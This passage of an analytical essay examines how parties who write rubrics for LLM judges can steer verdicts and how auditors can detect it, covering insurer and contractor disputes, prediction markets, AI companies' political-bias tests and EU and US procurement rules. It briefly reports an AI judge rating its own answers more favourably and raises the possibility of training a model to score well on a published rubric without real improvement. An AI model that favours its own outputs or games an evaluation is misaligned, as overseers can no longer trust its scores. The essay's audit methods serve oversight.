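The researchers then revised their own rubrics, for instance by adding conditions, capping scores and listing things not to reward. The fool rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement barely changed (0.531 to 0.519). In a validation test, a majority of human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits that the checking LLM flagged, so these rates are rough.

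A bigger limitation for disputes is that the fool rate counts only undeserved high scores. An insurer would care about those, but a patient would care more about valid claims that the rubric rejects. Adding conditions to a rubric tends to reduce undeserved high scores but increase wrongful rejections, so United Behavioral Health's guidelines might have had a very low fool rate. An auditor could reverse the attack by having an LLM write valid claims that the rubric would reject, such as one in which the superintendent gave the order aloud.

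### Checking verdicts against trusted ones

An audit that compares the judge's verdicts with reference verdicts on a fixed test set will expose a rubric that plainly doesn't work. But Ding and colleagues showed that this comparison can miss a rubric that goes wrong only on later cases.

A high score can also mislead on the test set itself. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports Google's advice on auditing LLM judges. If most of the test items are valid, a lenient judge looks accurate even if it catches few errors. Suppose 90% of the claims in an insurer's test set are valid. A judge that pays every claim is then right 90% of the time. Google recommends measures that correct for chance, such as Cohen's kappa:

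κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The judge that pays every claim has a kappa of 0, as it should. But kappa doesn't show which side the errors favour. In the earlier pass-mark example, marks of 50 and 70 both give a kappa of 0.41, although the insurer pays more than twice as many claims at 50. To see which side benefits, an auditor has to count wrongful payments and wrongful denials separately.

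This problem also appears with real LLM judges. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models mark 600 answers as accurate or inaccurate. The design of the judge rarely affected its accuracy, but detailed prompts lowered its leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 points. An auditor who checked only accuracy would have missed nearly all of these changes in leniency.

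Some cases also have more than one reasonable answer, but people who supply reference verdicts normally have to pick one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, propose asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable, called a response set. A person and an LLM might both think a comment could reasonably count as toxic or not toxic, and still choose differently when forced to pick. The paper proves that nobody can infer response sets from forced choices unless the instructions say how to settle such cases, for example by adding a "maybe" option.

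Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial LLMs, judges chosen by their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using response sets. People's actual response sets weren't available for these tasks, so the study simulated them under a range of assumptions. The 31% therefore shows a possible loss and doesn't measure the usual one. In the simulations, collecting both kinds of rating for only 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item.

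Response sets could help an auditor find where a rubric is steered. Suppose a panel of experienced arbitrators reads 100 claims and decides that 40 deserve payment, 40 deserve rejection and 20 could reasonably go either way. The general contractor's rubric gets the 80 clear claims right and rejects all 20 arguable ones. If the panel had been forced to choose and had split the arguable claims evenly, the rubric would have agreed with it 90% of the time. Judged against the response sets, which accept either verdict on the arguable claims, the rubric makes no errors. An auditor can see its tilt only by checking who won those 20 claims. Even then, the tilt may have an innocent explanation, since many legal systems require the claimant to prove her case and so decide unclear cases against her.

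### Swapping the parties' names

An auditor can swap the parties' names in each file, leave everything else the same, and run the case again. If the verdict changes, something other than the merits affected it. This would catch a rule to trust one company's records, or a judge that scores answers higher when they carry its developer's brand.

Some verdicts will change even when no names are swapped. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 difficult coding and mathematics questions, then repeated the run with identical instructions and randomness set as low as possible. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed between a win, a tie and a loss. If swapping names changed 23% of such a judge's verdicts, the names would probably explain very little of that change. An auditor therefore also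 has to repeat the unswapped run. Newer models may be steadier than GPT-4.1. The rate also depended heavily on the instructions, and was as low as 2.0% when they put accuracy first and asked for a verdict without reasoning.

Swapping names would reveal nothing in the conduit dispute, because the subcontractor loses for lack of a signature whatever the contractor is called. The rule burdens everyone who claims payment for extra work, and the company that wrote the contract is almost never the claimant. Philip Morris's minimum relative risk would also pass a name-swapping test, because it applied to every substance alike.

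Swapping roles works better where it is possible. A general contractor sometimes makes claims too, such as deducting cleaning costs from a subcontractor's pay. If its rubric requires a signed order for the subcontractor's extra work but only a supervisor's word for the cleaning, it holds the two sides to different standards. Where only one side ever files claims, as in insurance, the auditor needs another rubric to compare with.

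### Re-running cases under an independent rubric

Suppose an auditor gives the same LLM 1,000 past cases twice, once with the interested party's rubric and once with a rubric written by someone with no stake in the verdicts. The verdicts match in 880 cases. In the 120 that differ, the verdict under the interested party's rubric favours that party 85 times and the other side 35 times.

If the differences were random, each would be like a coin toss, and about 60 of the 120 would favour the author. The standard deviation for 120 tosses is √120 / 2, or about 5.5, so 85 is 25 / 5.5 ≈ 4.6 standard deviations above an even split. Fair coins would do this less than once in 100,000 tries. With *a* disagreements favouring the author and *b* favouring the other side, the general formula is:

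*z* = (*a* − *b*) / √(*a* + *b*) = (85 − 35) / √120 ≈ 4.6

The formula excludes cases on which the rubrics agree, but they matter for the size of the effect. The author wins 50 more cases per thousand under its own rubric, or five percentage points.

Random variation in the judge wouldn't normally produce such a tilt. When Yorke ran the same instructions twice, 105 outcomes changed, 56 towards one model and 49 towards the other. But random variation can hide a tilt by adding disagreements that favor neither side. If it added 200, split evenly, the rubric's author would still be 50 cases ahead, but only 50 / √320 ≈ 2.8 standard deviations from an even result. Running each rubric several times and taking the most common verdict would remove much of this noise.

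The 4.6 also overstates how surprising the result is, because it assumes the 120 cases are independent, when most of them might depend on a single definition. In that case, most of the differences in verdicts would come from one drafting choice, which an honest drafter could easily have made in the author's favour. The auditor should therefore also count the clauses that differ. If the rubrics differ in ten clauses that affect verdicts, and nine of the differences favour the author, the chance of at least nine doing so at random is 11/1,024, or about 1%. That is still suspicious, but far less so than one in 100,000.

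The comparison shows that the author's rubric is tilted relative to the other one, but not which of them is right. The independent rubric might accept any spoken instruction, and subcontractors might have invented the instruction in 60 of the 85 cases. The author's rubric would then be closer to the truth on those cases. To find out, the auditor could ask trusted people to read the 120 disputed files without telling them which rubric gave which verdict. This is much less work than reading all 1,000, but it misses mistakes that both rubrics share. If both wrongly require a signed order, they will agree on every claim that lacks one, so those claims won't be among the disputed files.

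### Finding the cases that matter to the author

Auditors often draw cases at random, which works badly when the rubric's author cares about only a few of them. If 2% of cases matter to the author, a random sample of 200 will contain four of them on average, and there is a 9% chance that it contains one or none. Even if the rubric led the AI to decide all four wrongly, the AI would still be right on 98% of the sample if it decided the other cases correctly.

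Suppose an insurer has 10,000 valid claims, 200 for $50,000 each and the rest for $500 each. Its rubric handles the small claims correctly but rejects half of the large ones. Its decisions are right 99% of the time, but the wrongful rejections save the insurer $5 million. The table compares ways of choosing 200 claims to audit.

| How the auditor chooses 200 claims | Large claims in the sample | Wrongful denials found |
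|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 2 |
| 100 large and 100 small | 100 | 50 |
| In proportion to the amount claimed | 134 | 67 |

Financial auditors have long used the last method, which they call monetary-unit sampling. It gives every dollar, rather than every invoice, the same chance of selection. Because the sample contains too many large claims, an auditor has to weight the results to estimate the overall error rate. With 100 claims of each size, the estimate is 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 0% = 1%.

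The author may have a stake in certain kinds of cases rather than in an amount of money written on the file. On a benchmark, these are the cases involving the publisher's own model, and in a grant programme they may be applications from a particular supplier. The author may not disclose such interests, but the auditor can search for them by sorting cases into categories and finding those in which the two rubrics disagree most lopsidedly. If she tests 40 categories at the usual 5% significance level, she should expect about two false alarms, so she would need fresh cases to check any pattern she found.

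### Running many reasonable rubrics

One independent rubric may be unusual too, since honest drafters differ in how strict they are. Researchers in other fields handle this kind of problem with specification-curve analysis. They list the reasonable choices at each step of a study, run every combination, sort the results, and see where the published one falls. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) did this with 960 combinations for a social-science study. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) plots each alternative estimate as a ratio to the published one, above a grid of the choices behind it, so readers can see which choices change the result.

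An auditor can do the same with the conduit claim. The contractor's rubric has six parts, and the table of changes near the start lists one alternative for each, which makes 2⁶ = 64 possible rubrics. The subcontractor wins under 63 of them and gets nothing only under the one the contractor wrote.

That result is weaker evidence of steering than it seems, because every alternative in the table was more generous to the subcontractor than the original. If the auditor also allows a weight of 5 for the order and a pass mark of 0.8, she wins under 116 of the resulting 144 rubrics (81%), and the contractor's rubric is one of 28 that reject the claim. So an auditor with a stake can steer the audit by choosing which alternatives count as reasonable, just as the author steered the rubric. Yorke recommends choosing a small set of alternative setups in advance and repeating each one unchanged.

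Testing the alternatives on a single claim shows only how fragile that verdict was. To audit the rubric itself, an auditor would run all 64 versions, including the author's, on the same 1,000 past claims and rank them by the share of claims paid under each. If that share is higher under at least 61 of the other 63, the author's rubric is among the three harshest. A rubric picked at random from the set would rank that low about 5% of the time.

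Yorke's experiment can serve as a small specification curve, although nobody suspected steering. It tested every combination of two sets of criteria and two output formats, with and without a short task description, for eight setups in total. One model's average score ranged from 49.4 to 53.9, and the default setup gave it the second-highest, 53.5. That ranking means little, because the top four setups were within a point of each other and the default's three runs differed by more than a point.

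The output format mattered most. Asking for a bare verdict lowered the score by 3.7 points on average, while the criteria and the description each moved it by less than half a point. Under the original criteria, the bare-verdict setup also raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%. That setup dropped some other instructions too, so the missing reasoning may not be the whole cause. In a dispute where a tie means the claimant loses, the contractor could gain a lot by asking for bare verdicts, and an auditor who varied only the criteria wouldn't notice.

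### Keeping the audited rubric in place

An audit covers only the version tested, so an author could pass it and then edit the rubric. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, present RULERS, a system that would make this harder. An LLM turns the written rubric into a fixed checklist with rules about evidence. The system uses the same checklist for every case and computes a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence from the file, which the software checks against the original where it can. Finally, the system adjusts the scores to match 200 human-scored examples.

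RULERS agreed with human scores better than four other methods did in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. On argumentative essays judged by GPT-4o mini, agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.46 when the model applied the raw rubric. Adjusting the raw scores to human examples, as RULERS does, raised agreement only to 0.54, so the adjustment explains only part of the gain. Removing the lock reduced agreement by 0.02 to 0.07, depending on the task, and some of those differences are small enough to be due to chance.

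The cited evidence would be useful in an audit. If the judge quoted the superintendent's instruction from the site log and still marked "ordered" as absent, a reader would see that the claim had failed because of the rubric's definition. An auditor could then count how many claims failed on that item alone. The judge's explanations are less reliable. Rao and Callison-Burch have their judges give a reason for every verdict, but warn that LLMs make up such reasons after the fact and that they don't replace human review.

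Hong and colleagues describe RULERS as a way to stabilise a given rubric, not to correct a flawed one, so locking the conduit rubric would make the AI deny the subcontractor's claim more consistently. An interested party could also influence the system through the 200 human-scored examples. If an insurer's own claims staff scored them, the system would learn to be as strict as the staff.

### What an audit can prove about intent

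These tests of verdicts can't show why the author chose the wording. Ding and colleagues used random search, without aiming for harm, and found one rubric that strongly shifted a judge's verdicts. Baumann and colleagues conclude that once the work is finished, nobody can reliably tell a manipulated choice of model and prompt from a legitimate one.

An auditor who finds a tilt may still be unable to tell whether the author intended it. Suppose that one author in ten steers on purpose, that 80% of those authors would produce a tilt as large as the one in the comparison above, and that 10% of honest authors would too. Out of 100 authors, 8 who steered on purpose and 9 honest ones would then produce a tilt that large, so the chance that any one of them did it on purpose is 8/17, or about 47%. These inputs are invented, but the answer will be uncertain whenever honest authors often differ by that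 much.

Drafts and emails can settle whether a rubric was steered when its verdicts can't. In *Wit*, they showed that finance staff had delayed a more generous set of criteria. For an AI adjudicator, the most revealing record might be the test log. If it showed that the author ran 40 versions on old claims and adopted the one that paid least, the low payouts would be hard to call an accident. It would be fairly reassuring if the log showed that the author wrote one version and adopted it before seeing any verdicts.

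People can discuss the purpose of a clause by phone, delete test runs, or test on a private account, so a lack of incriminating documents is weak evidence of innocence, especially if the author knew that somebody might ask for them. An auditor who only wants better wording doesn't need to determine whether the author is innocent, since she can recommend the same correction either way.

### Who can run the tests

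The comparison test requires the rubric, a large set of case files, the model with its exact settings, and an independent rubric. The party that wrote the rubric, or the company that runs the adjudicator for it, usually has the first three. The subcontractor has her own file and perhaps the rubric in her contract. She can change one clause and see whether she would have won. If so, she has shown that the clause decided her case, but not that the rubric is tilted in general.

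The subcontractor could pool her file with those of other subcontractors, but those who won have little reason to join in, and the comparison fails without their cases. If the auditor in the worked example had received only cases the author won, she would have found the 85 disagreements that favoured the author and none of the 35 that went the other way. The disagreements would all have favoured the author whether or not the rubric was slanted, because a case the author won can only change to a loss.

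Outsiders may also test a different judge from the one that gave the verdicts. Yorke fixed the exact version of GPT-4.1 for her main experiment. For an earlier comparison, she had used only the model's general name, in May and again in August, so she couldn't rule out that OpenAI had changed the model in between. If an auditor arrives a year after the verdicts, the company may have retired the model.

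Courts and regulators can demand material that a rubric's author won't hand over. Lawsuits revealed the DOGE prompt for humanities grants and the emails behind United Behavioral Health's guidelines, and reporters obtained the code that flagged veterans' contracts. Routine audits uncovered none of these. United Behavioral Health's audits checked whether reviewers were consistent but did not check whether the guidelines were sound.

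Case files often contain medical or commercial secrets, which gives companies a legitimate reason to refuse access. As a compromise, a company could run an outsider's rubric on its stored cases and release only the resulting counts. The outsider would have to trust the company to use all the cases and report the numbers honestly, unless a regulator could check.

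## Does publishing the rubric and its author's stake help?

Much of an auditor's trouble comes from not having the material, so an obvious remedy is to require the rubric's author to publish it. The author could publish four things, and the subcontractor in the conduit dispute would learn something different from each.

| What the general contractor publishes | What the subcontractor could learn |
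|---|---|
| The rubric's text | "Ordered" means a signed change order |
| Its own stake | The company that wrote the definition also pays the claims |
| The drafting history | Whether the company tried several definitions on old claims and kept the cheapest |
| Material for re-running the judge: the exact model, its settings and a set of past cases | How many claims the definition defeats, and how many would succeed under another one |

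Publishing the text alone may not help much, because reviewers in Ding and colleagues' experiments tended to prefer the altered rubrics. In the humanities and insurance cases, the drafting history came out only through lawsuits.

### Fixing the prompt before anyone bets

Andrew Hall's plan for prediction markets, posted on a16z crypto's website in January 2026, would publish the rubric's text and most of what outsiders need to re-run the judge. A market's creator would choose a dated version of the LLM that settles it, the exact prompt, and the sources the model may consult. The creator would commit to these choices on a blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter. Traders could inspect everything before betting, and once the event was over, the same model would run with the same prompt.

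Locking the prompt would stop anyone from changing the rules after seeing how the event turned out. Kalshi, for example, couldn't have waited until the end of April to decide which leaderboard defined the top AI model if the prompt had named one. But locking would also preserve a prompt that favours the creator's own bet.

Hall's answer to flaws in the judge is that traders who know about them can allow for them in the price. That works if traders know as much as the prompt's author does. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the judge answers "yes". Traders read the prompt, think "yes" is an even bet, and pay 50 cents. The author has run the prompt on hundreds of invented news reports and found that "yes" is 60% likely. If she published that result, the price would rise to about 60 cents and she would have no advantage. If she instead keeps the result to herself and buys 100,000 contracts without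 disclosing her stake, she pays $50,000 and can expect $60,000 back, even though she has published the whole rubric.

Other traders could run similar tests, since the model and prompt are public. In a market worth $200 million somebody probably would, and their bets would move the price. In a small market, testing might not be worth anyone's time.

The plan also assumes that traders who dislike a prompt can stay away. Hall writes, "If they don't like the setup, they don't trade." This is mostly reasonable for betting. Nobody needs to bet on what Zelensky wears, and Gu and colleagues kept their trading program out of Kalshi's AI-model market because its rule was vague. But Hall also describes people who quit prediction markets altogether because they felt cheated by a result. Being able to stay away hadn't protected them, since they left only after losing money.

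Staying away is also harder when most trading happens in one place. Hall worries that if every creator picks a different model and prompt, traders will be spread too thinly across markets, and he recommends moving towards standard combinations of the two. More people would examine a standard prompt than a one-off, but a trader who disliked it would have fewer alternatives.

The assumption is much weaker outside betting. A subcontractor can refuse the whole job, but a patient whose employer chose her health plan can't easily refuse its guidelines, and someone whose grant application is sorted by an AI may have nowhere else to apply.

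Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets*, a reply in the cryptocurrency press, raises a different objection. The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, because the order in which a chip finishes its parallel calculations varies slightly and the small differences can grow. A losing trader might therefore re-run the judge and get the opposite verdict. The article cites a project called EigenAI, which reported identical outputs in 10,000 test runs. It did this by requiring everyone to use the same model of chip and by replacing the usual mathematical software.

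An easier fix would be to commit in advance to running the judge several times and taking the majority answer, though neither fix would help with a slanted prompt. Close calls may be fairly rare, since Qwen Max rarely changed its answer on disputed Polymarket markets.

Hall's article also shows that disclosing a stake can tell readers little. The article's host invests in cryptocurrency companies, and a note at the end says that Hall advises technology companies, startups and blockchain protocols, but doesn't name them. Readers can tell that Hall might gain from a plan that uses blockchains, but not whether he would.

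### Unread terms and disclosed conflicts

Disclosure can help only if people read it. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part. A seller has little reason to worry about losing so few readers, so those readers can't do much to protect everybody else.

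People with more at stake presumably read more. A subcontractor with an unpaid $18,000 claim would study the definition of "ordered" closely, but she would already have signed the contract. Shoppers can now ask an AI assistant to read terms for them, which wasn't possible when Bakos and colleagues collected their data. An assistant could point out the definition, but it would need past cases to estimate the definition's cost.

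Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), students guessed the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had been able to look more closely. The students making the guesses always earned more for accuracy, but the advisers' pay varied:

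| How advisers earned more | Did the guesser know? | Average suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | Yes | about $16.50 |
| High guesses | No | about $20 |
| High guesses | Yes | about $24 |

Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough. They earned less than those who didn't know, while their advisers earned more. The same researchers suggested two reasons in a follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

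Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the setting. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found that disclosure made no difference to how often advisers deceived people. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers could choose whether to have a conflict at all, and those who would have to disclose one were more likely to avoid it. A company that had to print its stake at the top of a rubric might likewise let someone else write it, or it might feel that it had given fair warning and write a harsher one. Nobody appears to have tested this with rubric authors.

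The 2011 follow-up also found a partial remedy, as people discounted biased advice more adequately when they saw it next to unbiased advice. An arbitrator could get the same help if the software showed her the verdicts under the contractor's rubric and an independent one side by side. She would then know which claims depended on how the rubric was drafted, whereas a note about who wrote it would only make her suspicious of all the claims.

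### AI companies grading their own models

In autumn 2025, two AI companies published tests of political bias in chatbots. Each company wrote the rubric, chose one of its own models as the judge, and tested models it sells. The results had commercial as well as reputational value, because in July 2025 President Trump had ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of ideological neutrality. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's test to this pressure over "woke AI". Neither company's announcement mentions the order.

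The companies disclosed very different amounts, as OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) show:

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | About 500 prompts, with a few samples published | 1,350 pairs of prompts, all published |
| Judge | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
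| Instructions to the judge | A simplified version with the details cut | Published in full |
| Models tested | Four of its own | Two of its own and four rivals |
| Check with another company's judge | None reported | GPT-5, on a sample |
| Earlier drafts and their results | Not published | Not published |

OpenAI scored answers for five kinds of bias, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. It reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than earlier ones. Readers can see a general definition of each kind of bias but not how the judge was told to score it. Under one criterion, a refusal counts as biased only if OpenAI's own rules, the Model Spec, don't justify it. That standard may be sensible for checking whether a model behaves as intended, but it would be awkward for comparing OpenAI's models with a competitor's.

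OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses, including recipes and computer code, show signs of political bias. If one response in 100 were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. OpenAI acknowledges that the figure is low partly because people rarely send politically slanted questions. The trade publication The Decoder noted that the findings rest on OpenAI's own evaluation and definitions. Outsiders can't repeat the test from what OpenAI published.

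Outsiders can repeat Anthropic's test of political even-handedness. Each pair of prompts asks for the same kind of help from opposing political positions, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it, and an AI judge decides whether the model helped both sides equally well. Anthropic scored Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97%, xAI's Grok 4 at 96%, its own Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 at 95% and 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 at 89% and Meta's Llama 4 at 66%. Anthropic probably did not rig the rubric crudely, since its own models came third and fourth.

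The published details show a choice that may have helped Claude. Anthropic tested its own models with their system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to which it had recently added guidance on political even-handedness. It tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic said it used system prompts where they were publicly available, and warned that these prompts can noticeably affect the results. Because it disclosed the setup, a sceptic could rerun the comparison without any system prompts.

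The drafting history is missing here too. Anthropic says that nearly every model would have failed under a stricter definition of even-handedness and that a looser one would have missed subtle bias, so it "picked a happy medium". Readers don't know which other definitions it tried, or whether any of them would have changed the ranking.

### Whether other judges agreed

Anthropic had GPT-5 judge a sample of the same answers. The two judges agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% in a similar exercise with human graders. But most pairs were even-handed, so the judges would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.55, according to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical page that accompanies the data.

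For another measure, how often a model acknowledges opposing views, the company lowered the cut-off for Claude's scores from 0.5 to 0.1 to better match GPT-5's answers. The reported agreement on that measure therefore partly reflects the adjustment. Few readers of the announcement would have known this, but the technical page states it.

The judges differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one merely said that the issue was complicated, or when one side got a clearly more persuasive essay. Claude rated such pairs uneven. Both judges had the same rubric, so publishing it didn't settle how it should be interpreted.

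Outside researchers have since had the same problem. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) applied Anthropic's rubric to their own prompts in 16 languages. Three judges graded 2,419 pairs of answers from 11 models. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9% of the pairs even-handed, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini rated 97.2% even-handed. The researchers examined 12 of the disagreements by hand and thought Gemini had followed the rubric's intent in 11. GPT-5.4 mini tended to count any answer with substantial text as help, even if the answer rebutted the arguments the user had asked for.

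The wording may have contributed. The version Amayuelas and colleagues print instructs the judge to consider evidence and persuasiveness, but the three available answers mention only whether the assistant helped or declined. Outsiders can spot this mismatch because the text is public.

The third judge, Cohere's Command A, rated its own answers 12.9 points more even-handed than the other two judges did. Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini showed almost no bias toward their own answers. All three judges agreed on which topics produced the most uneven answers and in which direction, so those findings are more reliable than any headline percentage. The prompts and models differed from those in Anthropic's test, so this wasn't a repeat of it.

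Agreement between judges from different companies wouldn't prove that they are neutral either. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used judges from xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, which agreed closely (kappa 0.84 to 0.91). On a scale where positive numbers mean left-leaning, their average scores were 50 for a clearly left-leaning answer, −62 for a clearly right-leaning one, and 15.5 rather than 0 for a balanced one. Only one balanced answer was tested, and it may itself have leaned left. But judges trained on similar text might well share a lean, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

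Academic teams can avoid some of these problems easily. *Poli-Bias* (2026) measured bias about international conflicts with a Claude judge and tested no Anthropic models. The researchers then repeated the scoring with a judge from another company, hid the countries' names in some of the answers, and had two people rate 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. An AI company testing its own products could do the same, but it would have to use a competitor's model as the main judge.

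### Later scores

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. The company's later system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's safety tests, reported 98.3% without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. A Claude model was still the judge. Anthropic now reports results both with and without its system prompt, so readers can see the prompt's effect. But it also notes that older models' scores differ from those it published earlier because of "routine evaluation updates", and anyone comparing scores over time would need to know what changed.

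In October 2026 Anthropic announced an even-handedness score of 99% for its three Claude 5.5 models. The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, couldn't find the number of prompt pairs, the judge or the margin of error for that result (*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It*, 2026). The site ran 36 pairs of its own on two Claude models, and a judge from another company rated each model even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. That is consistent with 99%, but a model whose true rate was 90% would reach at least 34 about 29% of the time. The site's pairs also differed in design from Anthropic's, so its test is only a rough check.

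Outsiders can also ignore a company's rubric and write their own. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) compared about 148,000 texts from six models on 107 Swedish political issues with the parties' positions. GPT's texts were mostly neutral, which fits OpenAI's broad conclusion. Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender, although an earlier version had scored 96% on Anthropic's test. Both results can be right, because a model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still lean one way when the request leaves it a choice. A company that picks between those definitions of bias can influence which models look biased.

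### Writing to a published rubric

The main drawback of publishing the rubric is that people can tailor their submissions to it. Suppose the conduit rubric gives credit for time sheets with hour-by-hour entries. Before publication, 90 of 100 honest claims have such entries, and so do 20 of 100 inflated ones, so 82% of claims with hourly entries are honest (90/110). After publication, honest subcontractors tidy up their records and dishonest ones invent theirs, so the numbers rise to 98 and 80. The honest share falls to 55% (98/178), and the criterion loses most of its value, although eight more honest subcontractors get credit for their work.

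How much tailoring matters depends on the criterion. If the rubric rewards what its author wants, tailoring is just compliance. A subcontractor who learns that she needs a signature and asks for one before starting work has done nothing wrong, and the contractor gets the paper trail it wanted. Tailoring is a problem when a criterion is easy to fake. Perez-Richet and Skreta's analysis suggests that such criteria need stricter thresholds or independent checks.

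AI developers face a version of this problem. Now that Anthropic's prompts and grading instructions are public, any developer, including Anthropic, could train a model to do well on them without making it fairer in general. There is no evidence that Anthropic did so, and its models' rising scores may reflect real improvement. Anthropic could help settle whether they do by keeping some prompts private, testing each new model on both the public and private sets, and publishing the private prompts when it retires them.

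Secrecy is harder to justify when the rubric's author is a party to the dispute, because it prevents only the other side from adapting to the rubric. A general contractor that knows spoken orders don't count can have its superintendents give orders aloud, and a subcontractor who doesn't know the rule won't know to ask for a signature. The American Arbitration Association's private prompts don't give either side this advantage, because neither party sees them.

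### What the EU will require

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, classes some uses of AI as high-risk. These include helping courts interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, where the outcome has legal effects for the parties. An LLM judge that decided the conduit claim in Europe would probably be classed as high-risk.

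Providers of such systems must manage risks, keep logs, design for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy. They must also write technical documentation that covers the system's general logic, its main design choices and what it is meant to optimise. Regulators can demand this documentation, but the Act doesn't give the public access to it. Organisations that use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about individuals must tell those individuals that they are doing so. A person significantly affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

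These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The right to an explanation is in a different chapter from the postponed duties. But according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay also covers the section on which systems count as high-risk, so it is doubtful that anyone could rely on the right much sooner.

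The Act doesn't specifically require anyone to disclose who wrote a rubric or what the author stands to gain. A regulator could probably find a provider's built-in criteria in the technical documentation. But if the provider sells a general-purpose judge and the contractor supplies the rubric in its contract, the documentation might describe the software thoroughly without including the rubric's definition of "ordered".

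## Who should write the rubric instead?

Disclosure leaves the interested party in charge of the rubric. A more direct remedy is to have someone else write it, or to make the interested party share the writing. But writing the rubric is only one of six roles in an AI adjudication, and taking it away from the general contractor would achieve little if the contractor could get the same result through another role.

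| Role | What the general contractor could do with it |
|---|---|
| Writing the rubric | Define "ordered" as a signed change order |
| Choosing the model | Pick whichever LLM paid least on its old claims |
| Supplying the evidence | Forward the site log but not the emails |
| Running the judge | Run a case again after losing it |
| Paying for the judge | Take its business to a provider whose verdicts it prefers |
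| Hearing appeals | Decide what an unclear definition means |

Some roles are worse when one party combines them. A party that writes the rubric and supplies the evidence can make the outcome depend on a document that only it produces, such as a contractor's site log. If it also hears appeals, it gains from vague wording, as benefit plans did when they gave themselves discretion to interpret their terms. Paying for the judge is fairly harmless if the payer can't choose the provider or drop it. The trouble at the National Arbitration Forum came from combining paying with choosing.

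An institution with no stake can hold several roles at once, as the American Arbitration Association does when it writes its AI Arbitrator's instructions and runs the system. No one holding a role should gain from the verdicts, including through repeat business. A law firm that the contractor hires to draft the rubric has no direct stake in the conduit claim, but it could gain from a verdict for the contractor because it wants to be hired again.

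### Barring the drafter from the competition

US procurement law has a rule for a very similar problem. When a federal agency buys something by competition, it may hire a company to describe what it needs, and that company could describe its own product. Government contract lawyers call this kind of conflict "biased ground rules". Steptoe's *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule* traces the category to a 1995 decision by the Government Accountability Office, which hears complaints from losing bidders, and says the category is only implicit in the regulation.

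The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.5* (2026) contains two versions of the rule. If a contractor writes complete specifications for products that need no further development, it "shall not be allowed to furnish these items" for a reasonable period that lasts at least through the first production contract. If it writes or helps write a work statement, the document describing the job, it may not supply the resulting system or services. So a company that sets the performance criteria for an agency's computers may not supply that hardware in the first purchase.

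An agency doesn't have to prove that the company slanted anything, so it avoids the trouble auditors have in proving intent. Because the stated aim is to get unbiased advice and avoid allegations of favouritism, it is enough that the drafter had the chance to slant the draft.

The rule has wide exceptions. A company may write the work statement and still win the job if it is the only possible supplier, it helped develop and design the system, or more than one contractor helped prepare the statement. Companies may also provide specifications for their own products at the government's request, or help draft specifications as industry representatives under government supervision. An agency head, or a senior official acting for them, can waive the rule in writing.

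The exception for developers exists because the firms that know most about a new technology are usually the ones that built it. The regulation describes their advantage as unavoidable rather than unfair. The exception for joint work is easier to abuse, because two established suppliers could agree on a specification that suits them both and shuts out a third.

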